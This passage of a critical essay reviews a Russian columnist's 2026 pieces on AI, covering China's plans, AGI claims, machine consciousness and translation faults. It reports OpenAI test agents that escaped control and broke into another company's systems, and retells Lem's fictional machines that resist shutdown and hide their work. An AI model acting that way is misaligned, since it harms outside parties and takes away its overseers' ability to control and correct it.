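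The United States and China also want different things from AI. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley see a race to AGI, but Chinese officials hardly mention AGI. Chinese officials want robots to replace retiring workers and digital copies of the best city doctors to treat poor villagers. They also want AI to make it easier to track where citizens are, what they say and possibly what they feel. The Chinese government has said that AI tools should reach 90% of society by 2030 but has not explained how to measure that.

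The Communist Party also sees AI as a danger to itself, because chatbots can spread information the party does not control and job losses can lead to unrest. Wang reports strict rules on what chatbots may say, a ban on AI companions for children, and court warnings to companies against blindly replacing workers with AI. The authorities have also forbidden some leading AI entrepreneurs to leave the country. The column prints this whole passage in italics, but that doesn't show whether Ovchinsky admires such controls or is warning against them.

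According to Wang, Beijing is sceptical of calls to slow AI down because American export controls already leave China short of advanced chips, and a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Washington also opposes a slowdown, as Bavyrin (2026) notes in *Угроза от ИИ превзошла ожидания человечества* ("The Threat from AI Has Exceeded Humanity's Expectations"), and the usual American argument is that a pause would let China catch up. A pause that both sides kept could hardly preserve the American lead and also let China catch up. Each government's objection makes more sense as a fear that the other would cheat, which inspections might ease. Although both oppose a slowdown, Bavyrin also reports that they planned to discuss shared AI risks in New York in September.

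### What Russia might take from it

Xi's method would be familiar to a student of the Soviet planner Pobisk Kuznetsov. The column italicises Xi's remark that China's strength lies in choosing the right direction and following it consistently, and quotes him on the advantage of concentrating resources on the most important tasks. Soviet planners made the same claim for their system. Ovchinsky has compared the digital and Soviet economies in another Zavtra article, so he has probably noticed the parallel. He may well think that Russia, which has had a national AI strategy since 2019, should plan the same way.

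Wang's report only partly supports that conclusion. Concentrating resources helps when planners choose well and the resources exist. China has a vast home market, its own chip designers and hundreds of billions in promised state money, but still lacks the computing power it wants. Russia has also faced Western restrictions on advanced chips since 2022, and has a far smaller market and chip industry to make up for them.

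## What does he say about superintelligence, and how much of it is his own?

Larina and Ovchinsky's thesis of the three users covers the state, the soldier and the criminal. It does not include a machine that acts on its own account, which is the subject of most worries about superintelligence. The sales description of *Digital Revolution* comes closest to this when it warns about interdependent programs, but the danger it describes is a breakdown.

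The book also comes close to the subject of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of their bodies, because it covers implanted devices. The questions listed in its description include how people can protect themselves from cyberattacks, but not whether they should have implants, so Larina and Ovchinsky were probably interested in implants as one more thing a criminal could break into. The book came out in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November that year, so the book doesn't show what either of them thinks of chatbots.

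Ovchinsky's Zavtra columns of July to October 2026 do deal with AI itself, but most of their content comes from American and Polish journalists.

### Computing power

On 31 July, in "The AI Revolution", he relayed the New York Times reporters' account of why AI keeps improving. Adam Satariano, Paul Mozur and their two colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres. The number should double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. These figures are consistent, since 29 months allows a little over three doublings.

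The reporters link chips to intelligence through "scaling laws", the principle that AI can take on harder tasks the more data and computing power its developers give it. Strictly speaking, these laws predict only how accurately a model will predict text, so claims about jobs require a further forecast. In the article, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts that AI could do a huge amount of office work if the laws hold for another year or two.

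The article also cites doubters, including Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2025 and says that some kind of bubble has burst in every technological revolution. The column prints his remark and the passage on local protests against data centres in ordinary type. It italicises the chip figures, a comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American companies' share of the world's AI computing power (about 80%) and the prediction that geopolitical disputes will sharpen. If the italics are Ovchinsky's and not an editor's, he read an article about an investment boom mainly as one about power between states, as in his columns on Xi Jinping and the Pentagon.

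### Who controls OpenAI's AGI?

The column of 9 September, "Has AI Become Smarter than People?", combines two American articles published on 3 September. In the Washington Post's report, Greg Brockman tells journalists that Astra, OpenAI's new model, fits the company's definition of AGI, but he leaves readers to decide whether they agree. The Post adds that some industry leaders think existing systems have already reached AGI, while others think it is far off or find the idea useless. OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans but gives no test for it, so two people can agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

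A question in bold type follows, about how OpenAI will control its AGI. Ovchinsky probably wrote it himself, because it ties the Post's report to a separate New York Times article. Its wording implies that OpenAI already has AGI, but the Post left that open, and a few paragraphs earlier AGI was only Brockman's disputed claim.

The Times article is about OpenAI's disclosure in July that AI agents it was testing had escaped its control and broken into another company's systems. Much of it deals with regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research group, complains that a shop goes through more safety bureaucracy to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wants a law that makes companies report such incidents. He has also asked to co-sponsor a bill that would set up independent oversight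 and a way to shut down dangerous models.

Without Brockman, this could be a column about computer crime. An intrusion, an investigation and an outdated law are familiar material for a retired police general. The offender is different, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in and so none of the three users fits. The bold question is the closest Ovchinsky comes in these columns to admitting that the old scheme has a gap.

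Ovchinsky did not discover this subject himself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, had said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days of the resignation, Zavtra's Alexei Ivanov covered it in *ИИ «может убить всех нас к концу десятилетия»* (2026) ("AI 'Could Kill Us All by the End of the Decade'"). Because the newspaper was following the story, Ovchinsky's choice to write about it reveals less about what he personally believes.

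### Consciousness, reviewed by a chatbot

"AI and Consciousness", from a month later (4 October), is calmer. It presents Jeff Stibel's argument that intelligence and consciousness developed separately, so a more intelligent machine will not necessarily become conscious.

Stibel distinguishes cognition, which models the world and predicts it, from control, which keeps an organism going. A bacterium has a simple form of each. Even without a brain, it can follow a trail of glucose, and it maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. More complex control balances competing needs, such as hunger and exhaustion, but only locally. At the highest level, which the Russian text calls "settlement", an organism resolves conflicts across its whole system at once, with its own survival at stake. Stibel says that consciousness consists of this settling, rather than being caused by it.

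On this theory, language models have extensive cognition but lack the highest level of control, and they pursue goals that people set for them. Stibel does not rule out a conscious machine, but thinks it would have to maintain itself on limited resources and live with the consequences of its actions. One of his six predictions is that conscious involvement should rise when researchers increase the conflict between demands while keeping the sensory input the same.

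The criticism in the column appears under the heading "Comment by the Chinese AI DeepSeek". The chatbot's objections are sensible. Several leading theories tie cognition closely to consciousness, a thermostat (one of Stibel's examples of control without feeling) has no needs to balance, and the six predictions are too vague to provide much of a test. The best objection is an old one in philosophy. An organism might settle all its conflicts without any experience, and Stibel asserts that it could not, but doesn't explain why.

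DeepSeek's answer also agrees with the view that today's language models have no goals or needs of their own. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's account of itself depends on how its developers trained it. These are also not Ovchinsky's opinions. He chose to ask DeepSeek and print the answer, and a differently worded request might have produced a more favorable review.

The question in the column's subtitle is whether fear of a "machine uprising" is justified. Stibel's theory can't settle that even if it is right, because an agent that pursues a human goal by means nobody approved is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Ovchinsky's readers had learned of such agents in September.

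Bagdasaryan, a historian, objects to the phrase "artificial intelligence" itself. He argues that it humanises machines and leads people to think of rebuilding themselves as machines, with implants. He prefers "generative information technologies". His argument is partly religious, since he holds that people have souls and machines cannot. He had used "artificial intelligence" himself in the title of a 2020 paper with P. P. Baldin, *Перспективы развития искусственного интеллекта* ("Prospects for the Development of Artificial Intelligence"). His warning about the word is reasonable, but renaming a system that can break into a company's computers does not change what it can do. Ovchinsky keeps the usual terms, including "superintelligence", and leaves it to his sources to debate what they cover.

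### The Digital Golem

*Цифровой Голем* ("Digital Golem"), from about 12 October 2026, is the column that deals most directly with superintelligence. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a person brings to life and may lose control of. The subtitle is a question about whether superintelligent AI will ruin humanity or save it.

The first half follows a CNN report of 11 October on a commission of the medical journal The Lancet. The commission's 35 members estimated how many years of healthy life the world could lose to each of 17 threats by 2100. They judged that two of the threats, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction. They estimated the loss from AI at about 10.4 billion years, close to their estimates for obesity and natural pandemics.

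The 10.4 billion figure looks oddly low for something that might kill everyone. It is a little over one year for each person now alive, whereas extinction in the middle of the century would mean several hundred billion lost years by 2100. The figure is presumably an average over many possible futures, most of them without a catastrophe. Obesity can match it because a very large number of people are certain to lose a few healthy years to it. The commission also noted "considerable differences" between the forecasters it consulted on AI. Ovchinsky includes that caveat in plain type but puts the 10.4 billion in italics.

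The Russian text moves from "malicious use of artificial intelligence", in which the criminal or terrorist among the three users does harm with AI, to "malicious AI", in which the machine itself has bad intentions. English-speaking journalists often call AI that is out of control "rogue", and translating that as "malicious" implies that the machine has a motive. Whether or not that happened here, a reader can't tell which danger the commission measured.

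An unsourced sentence between the halves, which may be Ovchinsky's own, says that many leaders of Silicon Valley technology companies spoke in 2026 of possible catastrophic consequences from AI. It names Bill Gates, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The sentence especially needs a source because it attributes one opinion to six people without quoting any of them. Thiel fits the group poorly, since his best-known warnings are about the world government that fear of AI might bring about.

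The second half retells an article from the Polish weekly Polityka about *Golem XIV*, by the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem. Lem published the book's introduction in 1973 and the full text in 1981. The book is written as a set of lectures that a vastly intelligent computer gives at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in about 2026. In the story, the American army wants an ideal commander. Seconds decide a battle, which leaves no time for a computer to advise a general who then gives the order, so the designers remove the general from the chain of command.

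By about 2023 the machines are going wrong. Golem XIV insults generals and senators for their incompetence. Other machines stop communicating with people but keep working, and nobody knows on what. A team that comes to switch one off cannot get into the building. A plot to blow up the machines also fails, after a car's brakes come on by themselves, radios break and the plotters suddenly fall ill.

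Polityka credits Lem with foreseeing companies like Nvidia, which design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. That is a stretch, because Lem describes engineers who simulate a machine instead of building it. The passage about the army has aged much better. It gives the argument for taking people out of military decisions. Ovchinsky's readers had seen a milder version in June, in the Pentagon official's speech on drones run by AI.

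According to the heading over this half, Lem described the "end of the world" through AI more than 50 years ago. That overstates the story, even with the quotation marks. Lem's machines lose interest in people, and nobody dies in the clash at the server building. The story describes a loss of control, which is frightening and closer to what happened at OpenAI.

### How one column is made

Ovchinsky's working method is easiest to see in "AI with a Thought for the Future", of 28 October. The original is Kinstler's *How Silicon Valley Stole the Future* (2026). Beneath that title, the New York Times added two sentences of its own, stating that AI will reshape the world and asking whether its makers therefore get to control people's imagination too. Ovchinsky opens his column with those sentences in Russian, without quotation marks and before mentioning Kinstler, so anyone reading from the top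 will take them for his own.

The column then gives two sentences in quotation marks, followed by Kinstler's name, the newspaper and the date. The essay continues for many more paragraphs, with quotation marks only around what other people told Kinstler or wrote. In a passage on the years after the 2008 financial crisis, the historian Nils Gilman remarks that people felt their possibilities narrowing, and the Russian text presents this as something Gilman "told me". Kinstler did the interview, but the column carries Ovchinsky's name and photograph and the label "author's blog", so readers could take "me" to mean Ovchinsky. Placing the text under "Translations" would have avoided this confusion.

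Kinstler argues that technology companies are fighting over the right to predict the future. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promises that AI will bring people great freedom if Meta leads the way. Altman tells the UN Security Council that people may lose control of the future, and Amodei asks for a delay of a year or two. All three assume that owning the technology gives them special knowledge of what is coming. Kinstler compares them with Cold War forecasters such as Herman Kahn, who planned for nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, and Daniel Bell, who led a commission on the year 2000. Kinstler argues that these forecasters ranked futures as more or less probable and so narrowed what politics could attempt.

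The original title accuses Silicon Valley of theft. Ovchinsky's title is gentler, but his subtitle keeps the suspicion on American companies by asking whether "it", which in Russian could mean either AI or the future, can be handed over to Silicon Valley. The essay also relies on the British philosopher Jonathan White, who sees an open future as a resource of democracy because people can't fight for an alternative they can't imagine. White's point applies to any government that tells its citizens only one future is possible, including Russia's, but the subtitle steers readers away from that.

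The column also has asterisks after the names of Meta and the Carnegie Corporation, which helped set up Bell's commission. These are almost certainly there because Russian media have to flag organisations that the authorities have banned. A Moscow court banned Meta in 2022.

Zuckerberg's manifesto shows how hard it is to check a translated quotation. The column dates it to August and gives it a title that means "A Future for All". *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (Battelle, 2026) describes a very similar article by Zuckerberg, "The AI Future Is for Everyone", published in the Wall Street Journal on 29 July. These may be two different texts, or Kinstler may have the month wrong, so there is no reason to blame Ovchinsky for the discrepancy. The title's translation into Russian makes it little help in finding the original.

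### What belongs to Ovchinsky

The subtitles are the most consistent part of these columns that doesn't come from a named source. All five are questions: what consequences to expect, whether people are ready, whether fear of an uprising is justified, whether superintelligence means ruin or salvation, and whether Silicon Valley can have it. An editor may have helped write them. The questions let him raise an alarm without committing himself to it. He was apparently more ready to give an answer on China's plans, since the subtitle of the column on Xi states that AI is helping to turn the wish into reality.

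He brought AGI, extinction and machine consciousness to his readers within six weeks, so he probably thinks these subjects matter. It doesn't follow that he expects a catastrophe, and he also ran Stibel's reassurance about eight days before the Golem. The bold question about OpenAI is better evidence of his views. It suggests that he worries less about whether machines have minds than about who controls them, which would also fit his career.

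### Are such digests worth having?

Ovchinsky's articles give Russian readers American reporting that they would struggle to get otherwise. American newspapers charge for most of their articles, and since 2022 Russian bank cards have not worked for foreign subscriptions. Someone who read only Zavtra would have learned from Ovchinsky within a week that OpenAI had announced AGI and that others in the industry disputed it. He names and dates his sources and often keeps qualifications that a propagandist would drop.

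The translations are not reliable in detail, though. In the July column, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicts "a tenfold acceleration of the industrial revolution by ten times", which makes no sense. He has elsewhere spoken of a change ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast, and he surely meant the same here. The September column says Astra is designed to work with computers almost as it works with people, but the Post most likely wrote that it uses computers much as people do. The October column misspells Popular Mechanics as "Popular Mechanic". These slips are small, but the first one garbles a forecast that the column prints in italics.

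His selection of sources is harder to notice. Apart from Polityka, the outlets he credits in the five columns are American, so readers get an American argument about American companies and have no prompt in the format to ask what Russian developers are doing.

Blurred authorship is the most serious fault and the easiest to fix. In another Zavtra interview, Goncharov's *Языковые модели* (2026) ("Language Models"), the mathematician Vasily Gromov proposes that every text carry a label showing whether a person, a machine or both wrote it. Ovchinsky had already labelled DeepSeek's comments by putting them under their own heading. Kinstler's paragraphs have no heading, so readers can't tell as easily where her words begin.
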